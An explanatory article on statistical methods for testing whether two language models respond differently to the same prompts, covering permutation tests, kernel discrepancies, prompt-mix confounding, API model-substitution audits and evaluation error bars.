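# Testing whether two models respond differently to the same prompts

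## What is being compared: prompts, responses and model identity

A generative model takes a prompt and produces a response. Comparing two models conditionally means using a record of prompts and responses to decide whether the models would respond differently to the same prompt. Statisticians treat this as a variant of the two-sample problem, in which an analyst has observations from two sources and asks whether both sources follow the same probability distribution. Here, each response depends on its prompt as well as on the model, so a difference between two collections of responses may come from the prompts or from the models. The examples are language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, though little of the statistics requires the responses to be text.

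### A model as a rule from prompts to distributions

A language model produces a response one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step the model computes a score z_i, the logit, for every token i in its vocabulary. The serving software converts the scores into probabilities by the softmax formula

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

and draws the next token at random from them. The number T is the temperature. A high temperature spreads probability over many tokens, and a temperature near zero puts almost all of it on the token with the highest score. Multiplying the token probabilities along a response y gives the probability of the whole response to prompt x, written P(y|x). For each prompt, then, model P defines a conditional distribution P(·|x) over possible responses, and a second model Q defines another, Q(·|x).

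Because of the random draw, one model can give different answers to the same question, so different answers do not prove that two models are involved. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, also describe unintended variation. Servers process requests in batches, where the other requests affect the arithmetic, and successive requests may reach different hardware. When they sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the logarithm of each token's probability fluctuated around an average when it should have been constant. Setting the temperature to zero therefore does not guarantee identical answers.

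The prompt x here means the exact string. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) reports that writing Fisher's name with dots in a query significantly shifted the response distribution, though no reader would think the change meaningful. P covers everything behind the interface: weights, decoding settings, hardware, and any system prompt, which is the hidden instructions an operator places before the user's text. To an outside user, a change to the system prompt therefore looks like a different model.

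Comparing models also requires a prompt distribution π, which gives the probability π(x) that each prompt x enters the comparison. Drawing a prompt from π and then a response from P(·|x) produces a pair with joint distribution π(x)P(y|x). Keeping only the response gives the pooled, or marginal, distribution Σ_x π(x)P(y|x). A made-up model with two prompts and two answers illustrates all three distributions.

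| Prompt x | π(x) | P(yes) given x | P(no) given x | Joint: x and yes | Joint: x and no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is 91 prime? | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Is 97 prime? | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Pooled | | | | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The conditional columns show that the model is mostly right on both questions (91 is 7 × 13). The pooled row is close to an even split, and it would change if π changed, even if the model did not. The next section covers the errors that follow from this. The joint distribution records each answer together with its prompt. If two models receive prompts from the same π, their joint distributions are equal if and only if their conditional distributions are equal at every prompt that π can produce.

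Each observation is a triple of a prompt X, a response Y and the model identity Z, which is a label for the model that produced the response.

### Who makes the comparison, and with what access

Many users reach a model through an API, an interface to a company's servers, and cannot inspect what runs there. The provider may have quantized the model (stored its weights at lower numerical precision, which saves money), watermarked its text or trained it further. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) checked 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers could run a copy on their own machines as the reference model, the trusted side of the comparison. Their test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints as different from the reference. Some deviations were large. By the paper's distance measure,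 Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5-Turbo, a different company's model.

Developers run the same comparison on their own models, with P as the model before an update and Q as the model after it. They are often looking for side effects. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B (trained it further on a small dataset) and tested it on continuing Wikipedia passages. After one pass through the data, or 42 optimization steps, their test detected the change more than half the time, even when the training data was computer code. A developer who tests only the task targeted by the fine-tuning would miss this change.

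For an auditor, P and Q may be one endpoint on two dates, with Z marking the date. An initial compliance assessment is of little use to regulators if the provider later swaps the model. In their 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on models with public weights. They had no ground truth to check these against. Of the four providers they name as contacted, two did not reply and two declined to share details. Changes can also be unintended. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded Claude's responses for weeks in 2025 and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

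*API-TAIL* (2026), a recent method for detecting substituted models, starts from the observation that honest providers serve the same model in many legitimate ways. A difference is therefore not always a sign of misconduct, but a test of exact equality can still flag it, so the user has to decide which differences matter.

Most of these people have black-box access. They can send prompts, repeat them as often as the budget allows, usually choose the temperature and maximum length, and read the responses. They cannot see the model's weights, its internal activations or the probability of a response. They can only estimate that probability by repeating the prompt. If a model answers yes with probability 0.9, an estimate from 100 calls has a standard error of 0.03.

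Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities p_i, for the most likely tokens at each step. Researchers call this grey-box access. A single call then gives the probabilities that the hundred calls only approximated. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) found that only 164 of 710 reachable endpoints (23%) on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities, and only for the top 5 to 20 tokens.

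The same study measured how much the extra information improves detection. It made small alterations to five open models and scored each detection method by its AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of altered from unaltered models. The study's log-probability method reached 0.915, while the text-only test of Gao and colleagues reached 0.670. Hourly monitoring for a year would have cost $0.14 with the log-probability method and $146 with the text-only test. The benchmark and the log-probability method both come from this study, and the method uses only the first token of the response, so it can miss a change that appears later, such as a tendency to stop sooner.

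Choosing prompts carefully narrows the gap. In the 2026 paper, Chauvin and colleagues search for "border inputs", prompts on which two tokens tie for the highest score. At a temperature near zero, the model picks between the tied tokens at random. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and one token then dominates. Testing for this shift matched the best grey-box methods while using text alone, at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier black-box tests. But while prompts selected for their instability can show that something changed, they are little help in estimating how often the models differ on the prompts a user sends.

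An auditor may also have more access to one model than to the other. If the model is open-weight, the auditor can run the reference copy and compute its full probabilities, but receives little more than text from the API. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses this setting, which a later section discusses further.

### From samples to a decision

Suppose a tester asks each of two models "Is 91 prime?" four times. Model P answers no every time, and model Q answers yes every time. A two-sample test measures how surprising these answers would be under the null hypothesis, which is that both models have the same response distribution.

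The tester first picks a test statistic, a number that grows as the samples diverge. Here it can be the absolute difference between the two shares of yes, which equals 1. A permutation test then finds the range of values the statistic would take under the null hypothesis by reassigning the model labels on the answers. If the models are equal, these labels are arbitrary, and all 70 ways of splitting the eight answers into two groups of four are equally likely. Only two splits, the observed one and the same split with the labels swapped, give a difference as large as 1. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions, of a statistic at least as large as the observed one, which here is 2/70, or about 0.029.

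The tester rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at most a cut-off α, often 0.05, fixed before seeing the data. In this example, the tester rejects it. With three answers from each model, there would be only 20 splits, and the p-value could not fall below 0.10 however much the models differed.

Larger samples have too many splits to list, so the tester draws B of them at random. If b of the shuffled statistics are at least as large as the observed one, the valid p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1), which counts the observed arrangement among the possible ones. Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that the simpler formula, b/B, gives p-values that are too small and so rejects true null hypotheses too often. With B = 20 and α = 0.05, it rejects a true null hypothesis in 2 cases out of 21, nearly twice the nominal rate. With a thousand shuffles the excess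 is about a tenth of a percentage point, so the error matters most to someone who runs many tests and looks for extremely small p-values.

A permutation test assumes that observations are independent and identically distributed under the null hypothesis, but it doesn't require a formula for the distribution of responses. The assumption is usually plausible for repeated answers to one prompt in separate conversations. With several prompts, which labels can be swapped depends on how the tester assigned the prompts, as the section on design explains.

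A test's false-positive rate is the probability that it rejects when the models are equal, and a valid test keeps this rate at or below α. Its power is the probability that it rejects when they differ, which depends on the size of the difference, the number of responses and the choice of statistic. Gao and colleagues measured both by simulation, with 250 responses per model spread over 25 prompts and α = 0.05. Their test rejected 5% of the time when they compared the full-precision Llama-3.1 8B with itself. It rejected 8% of the time when they compared that model with a version quantized to 8 bits, and every time when they compared it with the 8-bit version of the larger Llama-3.1 70B.

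The 8% figure shows why a failure to reject is weak evidence of equality. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists taking a failure to reject as showing equality among the common misreadings, along with the belief that a p-value is the probability that the null hypothesis is true. No test can avoid the problem entirely. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) gives a construction that defeats any test at a fixed sample size n. Draw n² observations from a distribution p, and let q pick uniformly among those n² values. More than half the time, n draws from q contain no repeats and are then indistinguishable from n draws from p, although the distributions differ. Every test is therefore better at detecting some kinds of difference than others, depending on the choice of statistic.

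### Kernels and the maximum mean discrepancy

Choosing a statistic is easy for yes-or-no answers, because one can compare the share of yes answers in each sample. It is harder for free text, because two samples of long responses may contain no exact duplicates. A kernel addresses this by scoring how similar two responses are. It is a function k(y, y′) that equals the inner product of the responses' feature lists, φ(y) and φ(y′). The features may be word counts or the token at each position, and the lists may be infinitely long, because only k has to be computable.

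The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is the distance between the average features of two distributions. Gretton and colleagues show that its square requires nothing beyond average similarities. For a single prompt x, let Y and Y′ be independent responses from P(·|x), and W and W′ independent responses from Q(·|x). Then

MMD² = E[k(Y, Y′)] + E[k(W, W′)] − 2 E[k(Y, W)]

The first two terms are the average similarity within each model's responses, and the last subtracts twice the average similarity between the two models' responses. If the models are equal, all three averages are the same, so the expression is zero.

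The simplest kernel is 1 for identical responses and 0 otherwise. The model in the table answers yes to "Is 91 prime?" with probability 0.2. If a second model answers yes with probability 0.5, two answers from the first model match with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, two from the second with probability 0.50, and one from each with probability 0.50. The squared MMD is then 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. With this kernel, the squared MMD always equals the sum of squared differences between the two models' answer probabilities, here 0.3² + 0.3².

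The tester estimates each expectation by averaging over pairs of observed responses, excluding pairs of a response with itself. This makes the estimate unbiased, though it can be negative. The tester then shuffles the labels and recomputes the estimate to get a p-value, as before.

A squared MMD of zero implies equal distributions only for some kernels, called characteristic kernels. The kernel that Gao and colleagues prefer, which counts the positions at which two responses have the same token, is not characteristic. Suppose one model writes AA or BB and another writes AB or BA, each with equal probability. They never produce the same output, but each letter is equally likely at each position under both models, so the squared MMD is exactly zero. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because the kernel needs few samples to detect the alterations they care about.

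The MMD as described so far compares responses to one prompt. Extending it to many prompts means comparing families of conditional distributions. *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings* (Moskvichev, Chau and Sejdinovic, 2026) calls this a central problem in statistics. It arises, for instance, when medical researchers compare the outcomes of treated and untreated patients with the same characteristics. Here the prompt corresponds to the patient's characteristics and the model identity to the treatment. The question is whether knowing the model identity Z helps to predict the response Y when the prompt X is already known.

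## How ignoring the prompt hides or exaggerates differences

The easiest way to compare two models is to pool each model's responses, ignore the prompts and run an ordinary two-sample test. This test can miss a disagreement that occurs on every prompt, and it can also show a large difference between two identical models.

### Opposite answers that cancel

Suppose half of the prompts ask "Is 97 prime?" and the other half ask "Is 91 prime?" Model P says yes to 97 with probability 0.9 and to 91 with probability 0.1. For model Q, these probabilities are swapped. P is right 90% of the time and Q only 10%, but each model says yes to half of the questions, because (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5.

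The pooled distributions are equal, so a pooled test cannot tell the models apart, however much data the tester collects. With the exact-match kernel of the previous section, the squared MMD is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 on each question and zero for the pooled answers. If the tester draws the prompts at random, a pooled test at α = 0.05 rejects 5% of the time, as it would for two copies of one model. If the tester instead asks each question equally often, the rejection rate falls to about 0.1% in large samples, because the count of yes answers then has a variance of 0.09 per answer, while shuffling the pooled labels implies 0.25.

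Information theory gives a way to measure what pooling loses. The entropy of a yes-or-no answer with probability p of yes is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy measures uncertainty, and is 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 0 for a certain answer. The mutual information I(Z;Y) is how much learning the model identity Z reduces the entropy of the response Y, on average. It is zero only when Y and Z are independent. The conditional version, I(Z;Y|X), is the same quantity computed among responses to one prompt X and then averaged over prompts. It is zero only if the models have the same distribution of responses to every prompt that both can receive.

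If each model supplies half of the answers, a pooled answer has an entropy of 1 bit whether or not one knows the model, so I(Z;Y) = 0. Knowing only the question also leaves 1 bit, because P and Q usually give opposite answers to it. Knowing both the question and the model leaves h(0.9) = 0.47 bits. The conditional mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, out of a maximum of 1.

### Refusals that follow the prompts

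For the opposite error, take two identical models that refuse 80% of risky prompts and 5% of ordinary ones. One model's log contains 10% risky prompts and the other's contains 40%, perhaps because one serves a tutoring site and the other a public chat page. The pooled refusal rates are

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5%

0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 35%

With 200 responses in each log, the expected counts are 25 refusals in one and 70 in the other. A standard test of equal proportions on those counts gives a p-value of about one in eight million. The result is statistically correct because the refusal rates in the two logs differ, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that one model is more cautious than the other.

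Giving the models different mixes of prompts can even reverse a real difference, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose the model whose prompts are 10% risky becomes stricter and now refuses 90% of risky prompts and 10% of ordinary ones. It is then more likely than the other model to refuse either kind of prompt, but its pooled refusal rate is 18%, compared with 35% for the more lenient model.

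### Why false alarms need unequal prompts

The two errors do not arise under the same conditions. Imagine someone trying to guess which model produced a record. This person can read the prompt first and then the response, or the response first and then the prompt, and ends up with the same total information either way. The chain rule for mutual information expresses this as

I(Z;X,Y) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;Y|X) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;X|Y)

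If both models receive prompts from the same distribution π, the prompt alone gives no clue to the model, and I(Z;X) = 0. What remains is

I(Z;Y|X) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;X|Y)

Mutual information is never negative, so the pooled quantity I(Z;Y) cannot exceed the conditional quantity I(Z;Y|X). With a shared prompt distribution, pooling therefore cannot create a difference between models that are equal at every prompt. It can hide a conditional difference, and the amount hidden is I(Z;X|Y). In the example of the two prime questions, pooling hides all 0.53 bits. Without the prompt, a yes is equally likely to have come from either model, but a yes to "Is 97 prime?" came from P with probability 0.9.

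This is true of the distributions, but a test on a finite sample can still go wrong. If a tester draws ten prompts separately for each model, chance may put one risky prompt in one set and four in the other. With hundreds of responses to every prompt, a pooled test will readily detect the difference caused by this uneven draw.

When the prompt distributions differ, the same chain rule gives

I(Z;Y) = I(Z;Y|X) + I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|Y)

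For identical models the conditional term is zero, so the pooled information can be at most I(Z;X), the information the prompt carries about the model. In the refusal example, with equal numbers of records from each log, knowing whether a prompt is risky gives 0.091 bits about which log it came from. Knowing whether the model refused gives 0.052 bits, which is within this limit.

A second chain rule separates the two kinds of difference. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between distributions p and q is D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q), which is zero only if they are equal. Write π_P and π_Q for the prompt distributions of the two models. The probability of a prompt and response together is a product, and the logarithm of a ratio of products is a sum of logarithms, so averaging gives

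D(π_P P ‖ π_Q Q) = D(π_P ‖ π_Q) + Σ_x π_P(x) D(P(·|x) ‖ Q(·|x))

The left side compares the joint distributions of prompts and responses. The right side contains the prompt-mix difference and the average conditional difference. In the refusal example, where π_P is the log with fewer risky prompts, the joint divergence is 0.33 bits, all from the prompt mix. The divergence between the pooled refusal rates is smaller, at 0.19 bits, because discarding the prompts can only lower a KL divergence. For the two prime questions, the prompt-mix difference is zero and the conditional difference is 2.54 bits, but the divergence between the pooled responses is zero.

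The formula weights conditional differences by π_P, so it leaves out any disagreement on prompts that P never receives. If P receives a prompt that Q never does, the prompt-mix term is infinite, however similar the models are.

Comparing the joint distributions of prompts and answers therefore detects differences that cancel out across prompts, but it can still produce false alarms when the prompt distributions differ. For this reason, *PromptSplit* (Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia, 2026), a method for finding the prompts on which models disagree, relies on both models receiving the same distribution of prompts. A later section covers corrections for logs in which these distributions differ.

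### How far prompt mixes differ in practice

The severity of the false alarms depends on how much real prompt mixes vary. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured this variation using WildChat, a log of about a million queries from April 2023 to May 2024. The users received free access to OpenAI models in exchange for consenting to the use of their data. Seegmiller and Preum kept the opening message of each English conversation and divided the messages by time, region and type of user. They defined user types by how early a person had joined and how many queries the person sent per day.

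The researchers compared two sets of 1,000 prompts using MAUVE, which converts texts into numerical vectors, sorts the vectors into clusters and compares how often each set falls into each cluster. A score near 1 means the sets are similar, and a score near 0 means they barely overlap. Even two random samples from one log will not match perfectly, so they also scored 72 random pairs as a baseline.

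| Sets of prompts compared | Average MAUVE |
|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0.96 |
| Different user groups | 0.61 |
| Earlier and later periods | 0.54 |
| Different regions | 0.05 |

The gap between periods grew with the time between them. In a small sample that the researchers read themselves, later prompts tended to be longer and to contain more formatting instructions, and heavy users often sent variations on a template. When an auditor compares a service's logs from before and after a suspected update, the users may have changed their prompts over those months even if the provider didn't change the model.

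The regional score needs more caution because imperfect language filtering may account for some of the gap. The study was meant to cover only English, but one of the sample prompts from Paris is in French. The size of the shift also depends on the measure. Between user groups, a score based on overlapping word sequences fell only from 0.57 to 0.49, and a measure based on how well a language model predicts the prompts stayed closer to its random baseline.

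WildChat is also a single log, and the study split it into subsets without comparing the prompts sent to two different models. Whether the prompts sent to two competing models differ as much as those subsets depends on how users choose between the models. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, found that creative roleplay and coding assistance were both especially popular. If users favour one model for fiction and another for code, the two logs will differ because of the prompts alone.

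### Image scores with and without the prompt

Researchers who evaluate image generators have met the cancelling problem in a widely used score. The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, compares generated images with a set of reference images. A neural network called Inception V3 turns every image into a list of features, and the evaluator fits a Gaussian distribution to each set of features. If P stands for the source of the reference images and Q for the generator, the distance is

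FD(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + Tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P^½ Σ_Q Σ_P^½)^½)

Here μ is the average feature vector, Σ is the covariance matrix (which records how the features vary together), and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula does not use the prompts, and with a single feature it reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations.

Koo, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance*, give the example of a generator that draws a perfect cat when asked for a dog and a perfect dog when asked for a cat. Its FID is close to zero, because the collection as a whole contains the right animals. They propose instead to compute the distance for each prompt and average over prompts:

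cFreD = E_x[FD(P(·|x), Q(·|x))]

Soloveitchik and colleagues introduced this formula in *Conditional Frechet Inception Distance* (2021), and Koo and colleagues adapted it to text prompts and newer feature extractors.

Evaluators often have one reference image per prompt, which is too few to estimate a separate covariance for each prompt. They can instead use an equivalent expression that needs only averages over the whole dataset. It adds up terms for the differences in average features, in how image features covary with prompt features, and in the variation that the prompt leaves unexplained. The equivalence assumes that average image features are a linear function of prompt features and that the unexplained variation is the same for every prompt, but real images may violate either assumption.

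The calculation can be shown with a single feature that codes dogs as +1 and cats as −1 in both prompts and images. The covariance with the prompts is +1 for the reference images and −1 for the swapped images. Both sets of images have mean 0 and variance 1, so the ordinary Fréchet distance is 0. The covariance term is (1 − (−1))² = 4, and cFreD is also 4.

*On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs* (2019) proposed an earlier measure, the Fréchet joint distance, which combines image and prompt features into one vector and applies the ordinary formula to it. A factor α scales the prompt features. If the evaluator concatenates the two sets of features, the swapped animals have a joint distance of 4α² for α up to 1 and 4 for any larger α. At α = 0 the prompt is ignored and the distance is 0, so the measure misses the error again. Soloveitchik and colleagues prove more generally that the conditional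 distance can be read as a joint distance that gives the condition extra weight.

Koo and colleagues tested whether the conditional distance, cFreD, ranks image generators more like people do. They also included an ordinary Fréchet distance computed with features from DINOv2, a newer network from the family they used for cFreD. This helps separate the effect of conditioning from the effect of better features.

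| Benchmark | Agreement with people | FID | Ordinary distance, DINOv2 | cFreD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2, ten image sources | Pairs in the same order | 86.7% | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| Parti-Prompts, four models | Correlation | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| COCO, nine models | Pairs in the same order | 41.67% | 36.11% | 66.67% |

The gains on the first two benchmarks are slight. On HPDv2, the improvement amounts to two of the 45 pairs formed by ten image sources. On Parti-Prompts, all three distances put the four models in the same order as people did. That result is also not an independent check, because Koo and colleagues chose their feature extractors after testing every combination of 43 image networks and 43 text networks on Parti-Prompts.

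COCO gives stronger evidence for conditioning. It covers newer generators, and FID ranked Stable Diffusion 2.1 first, while people ranked it seventh of nine. The improvement in agreement with human rankings, from 36.11% to 66.67%, is hard to attribute to image features alone. Three scoring models trained on human preferences reached 80.56%. But people may prefer one image to another for many reasons besides its fit to the prompt, so agreement with their rankings is only indirect evidence that a distance detects conditional differences.

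### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The first version of *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's accuracy rose. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Both versions of each model answered the same questions, so a different mix of prompts could not have caused the changes.

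Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test's prompts were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering yes, without doing any arithmetic. They tested the same models on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always called a number prime, while the June version almost always called it composite. In their interpretation, the default answer had changed, but the ability to test for primes had been poor all along.

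A simplified calculation shows how much depended on π. Suppose the March model calls a number prime with probability 0.976, whatever the number is, and the June model does so with probability 0.024.

| Numbers in the test | March accuracy | June accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All prime | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| All composite | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| Half of each | 50% | 50% |

A comparison of the same two models can appear to show a collapse in performance, an enormous improvement or no change, depending on which numbers are in the test. A conditional test would find a large difference in all three cases because it compares the models' answers for each number instead of scoring them as right or wrong.

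Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers, and in the revised paper GPT-4's accuracy falls from 84% in March to 51% in June. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50% on an evenly balanced set, so the June figure fits a default answer, but the March figure does not. Narayanan and Kapoor had used different composites. They excluded every number with a factor below 30 to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit, which left only about 5% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000. The revised paper drew its composites evenly from the range, so most of them were easier, and the March model did recognize those divisible by 2 or 5.

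Both findings can therefore be true. The March model seems to have recognized the easy composite numbers and called the hard ones prime. Accuracy did fall for numbers drawn evenly from that range, though by far less than originally reported. That drop still does not show that the model had lost an ability, because the June version also no longer wrote out its reasoning when asked, and a different prompt might have restored the better answers.

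Some press coverage also confused the pooled rate with the conditional one. Fortune (2023) reported that the March model had identified 17077 as prime 97.6% of the times it was asked, which would be an estimate of P(yes|x) for a single prompt. The figure was actually the share of correct answers across 500 different numbers, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* explained. A model that always answers yes to 488 of the numbers and no to the other 12 has the same pooled rate as one that answers yes to each number with probability 0.976.

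Another experiment in the revised paper shows that a nearly steady overall rate can hide many changed answers. Chen and colleagues gave the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls. The March version answered 94.3% of them and the June version 96.7%, but 27% of the model's opinions changed. To see how much of this was chance, they ran each version twice. The two March runs disagreed on 2.8% of the questions and the two June runs on 7.0%, so random variation explains only a small part of the change.

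## Designing a valid comparison on shared prompts

The poll experiment by Chen and colleagues already combined shared prompts with a measure of chance variation. The remaining steps are to state the null hypothesis precisely and compute a p-value.

### The null hypothesis in two forms

A conditional test asks whether the two models have the same response distribution at every prompt that the comparison covers:

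H₀: P(·|x) = Q(·|x) for π-almost every x

"π-almost every" means that the equality can fail only for prompts that have zero probability under π. If π is uniform over 200 prompts, H₀ requires the equality to hold for all 200 but not for any other prompt.

Equivalently, the hypothesis is that the response Y is independent of the model identity Z given the prompt X. If it holds, someone who knows the prompt cannot predict the response any better by learning which model wrote it.

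To see that the two forms are equivalent, take a prompt x and let e be the share of its responses that come from P, with e strictly between 0 and 1. Without the labels, the responses to x follow the mixture e·P(·|x) + (1 − e)·Q(·|x). Conditional independence means that knowing the label doesn't change this distribution, so P(·|x) and Q(·|x) both equal the mixture and therefore each other. Conversely, if P(·|x) and Q(·|x) are equal, both equal the mixture, so the response is independent of the label given x. If e is 0 or 1, only one model has answered x, and the data cannot show whether the models respond differently to it.

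Yan and Zhang (2022), in *A Nonparametric Two-sample Conditional Distribution Test*, add a caveat to this equivalence. Tests of conditional independence usually assume that every record, including its label, is a random draw. Someone who collects exactly 500 responses from each model has fixed the labels in advance, and Yan and Zhang doubt that it makes sense to treat them as random. Lee, Cha and Kim (2026), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, address this by choosing a total slightly below the full sample size, using a binomial draw to split that total between the two groups, and keeping only that many records from each. The permutation test described below doesn't need this step because it takes the number of responses from each model as given.

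Unlike someone working from logs, an experimenter who can query both models can also send each prompt to both equally often, which makes e equal to ½ everywhere. Z is then unrelated to X in the sample itself, so the prompt mix can't differ between the models, even by chance. This also gives a direct comparison at each prompt, whereas Lee and colleagues prove that for continuous X, a valid test has no useful power without further assumptions (see the section on logs).

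### Shuffling labels within a prompt

Suppose that H₀ is true and that each model answers prompt x m times in separate conversations. As in the permutation test for a single prompt, every way of dividing the labels among the 2m responses is then equally likely, and statisticians call such responses exchangeable. Responses to different prompts can have very different distributions even under H₀, so the labels may move only among responses to the same prompt. The within-prompt shuffle works as follows:

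1. Choose the n prompts, the number m, the test statistic T and the cut-off α before collecting data.
2. Send every prompt to each model m times, in separate conversations and in mixed order.
3. Compute T with the true labels.
4. For each prompt separately, put its 2m responses together, label m of them P at random and label the rest Q.
5. Recompute T.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 B times and compute the p-value (b + 1)/(B + 1) as before.

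With one response per model, each prompt has two possible labelings, and n prompts have 2ⁿ. A made-up example with five prompts has 32, few enough to list. A grader scores each response from 0 to 100, and T is P's average score minus Q's.

| Prompt | Score of P | Score of Q | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 91 | 1 |
| 2 | 71 | 69 | 2 |
| 3 | 55 | 52 | 3 |
| 4 | 38 | 34 | 4 |
| 5 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
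| Average | 55.2 | 52.2 | 3 |

Swapping the labels on a prompt reverses the sign of its difference. Of the 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign the labels, only the true one gives an average of 3 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 1/32, or about 0.031. This is the smallest p-value the test can give with five prompts and one response per model. A two-sided test also counts the assignment that reverses every sign, so its p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, which is above the 0.05 cut-off.

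Shuffling all ten responses together, regardless of prompt, gives a different result, a p-value of 0.42, because 105 of the 252 ways to pick five of the ten scores for P produce a difference of at least 3. Many of these assignments give P the easy prompts and Q the hard ones, which could not have happened because both models answered every prompt. The test therefore compares the small, consistent gap between models with large variation between prompts that could not have caused it.

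Shuffling whole prompt–response pairs is correct for a different design, in which the two samples' prompts come from separate random draws from the same π. Gao and colleagues define their test for this design. Under H₀, all the pairs are then independent draws from one joint distribution, so any pair could have landed in either sample.

| How the models received prompts | Shuffle within prompts | Shuffle whole pairs |
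|---|---|---|
| Each prompt went to both models | Valid | Not exact; usually too cautious when T compares averages |
| Separate draws from the same π | Valid, but only prompts that both models received add information | Valid |
| Draws from different prompt distributions | Valid, with the same limitation | Invalid, because a prompt-mix difference can cause rejection |

A test with a valid shuffle can still miss a difference if T is badly chosen. In the example with the two prime questions, P answers yes more often to one question and less often to the other, so the average difference is zero. Averaging the absolute difference on each prompt prevents this cancellation, but it requires more than one response per model. With one response each, swapping the labels changes only the sign of the difference, so every shuffle gives the same T and the p-value is always 1. With two responses per model,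 each prompt's four responses can be split into two pairs in three ways. Five prompts then give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so the p-value can go as low as 1/243, or about 0.004.

### These prompts or a population of prompts

A small p-value from the within-prompt shuffle is evidence that the models respond differently to at least one of the tested prompts. The shuffle treats the prompts as fixed and accounts only for randomness in the responses, so collecting more responses per prompt increases its power, even with only one prompt.

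The claim that P scores higher than Q on average over everything users ask needs more, because a different set of prompts could have produced a different average. For this claim, the prompt is the sampling unit. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from an unseen population of questions. Let d(x) be the difference between the two models' expected scores on prompt x, and let ω² be the variance of d(x) across prompts. Let σ_P² and σ_Q² be the average variances of repeated scores on the same prompt. With n independent prompts and K responses per model to each, the variance of the estimated average difference is

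(ω² + σ_P²/K + σ_Q²/K) / n

Raising K reduces only the noise in the responses. Even with unlimited responses, ω²/n remains, and only more prompts can reduce it.

Miller illustrates the formula with answers that are either right or wrong. Each model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, and the two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5. Then σ_P² and σ_Q² are 1/6 and ω² is 1/12. Miller gives ω² as 1/9, which does not follow from the stated variances, so the figures below are recalculated. The table gives the smallest average difference that a two-sided test at α = 0.05 would detect with 80% power.

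| Prompts | Responses per model to each prompt | Total responses per model | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 1 | 198 | 12.9 points |
| 198 | 10 | 1,980 | 6.8 points |
| 198 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.7 points |
| 1,980 | 1 | 1,980 | 4.1 points |

For the same number of calls, using ten times as many prompts is better than collecting ten times as many responses per prompt. An analyst who treats 1,980 responses to 198 prompts as 1,980 independent observations will report too small a standard error. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, avoids this by resampling prompts together with all their responses.

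Prompts that resemble each other raise the same issue. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages, and on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text. Allowing for these groups made the standard error 1.9 times as large on MGSM and three times as large on DROP. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used 30 questions about self-interested behaviour, each in six paraphrases, and therefore resampled the questions rather than the 180 paraphrases. The smallest detectable change ranged from about 3 points, for a model that nearly always gave the desired answer, to about 11 points, for one whose answers varied more.

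Sharing prompts also makes the estimate more precise. If s_P and s_Q are the models' scores on the same prompt, the variance of the average difference is

(Var(s_P) + Var(s_Q) − 2 Cov(s_P, s_Q)) / n

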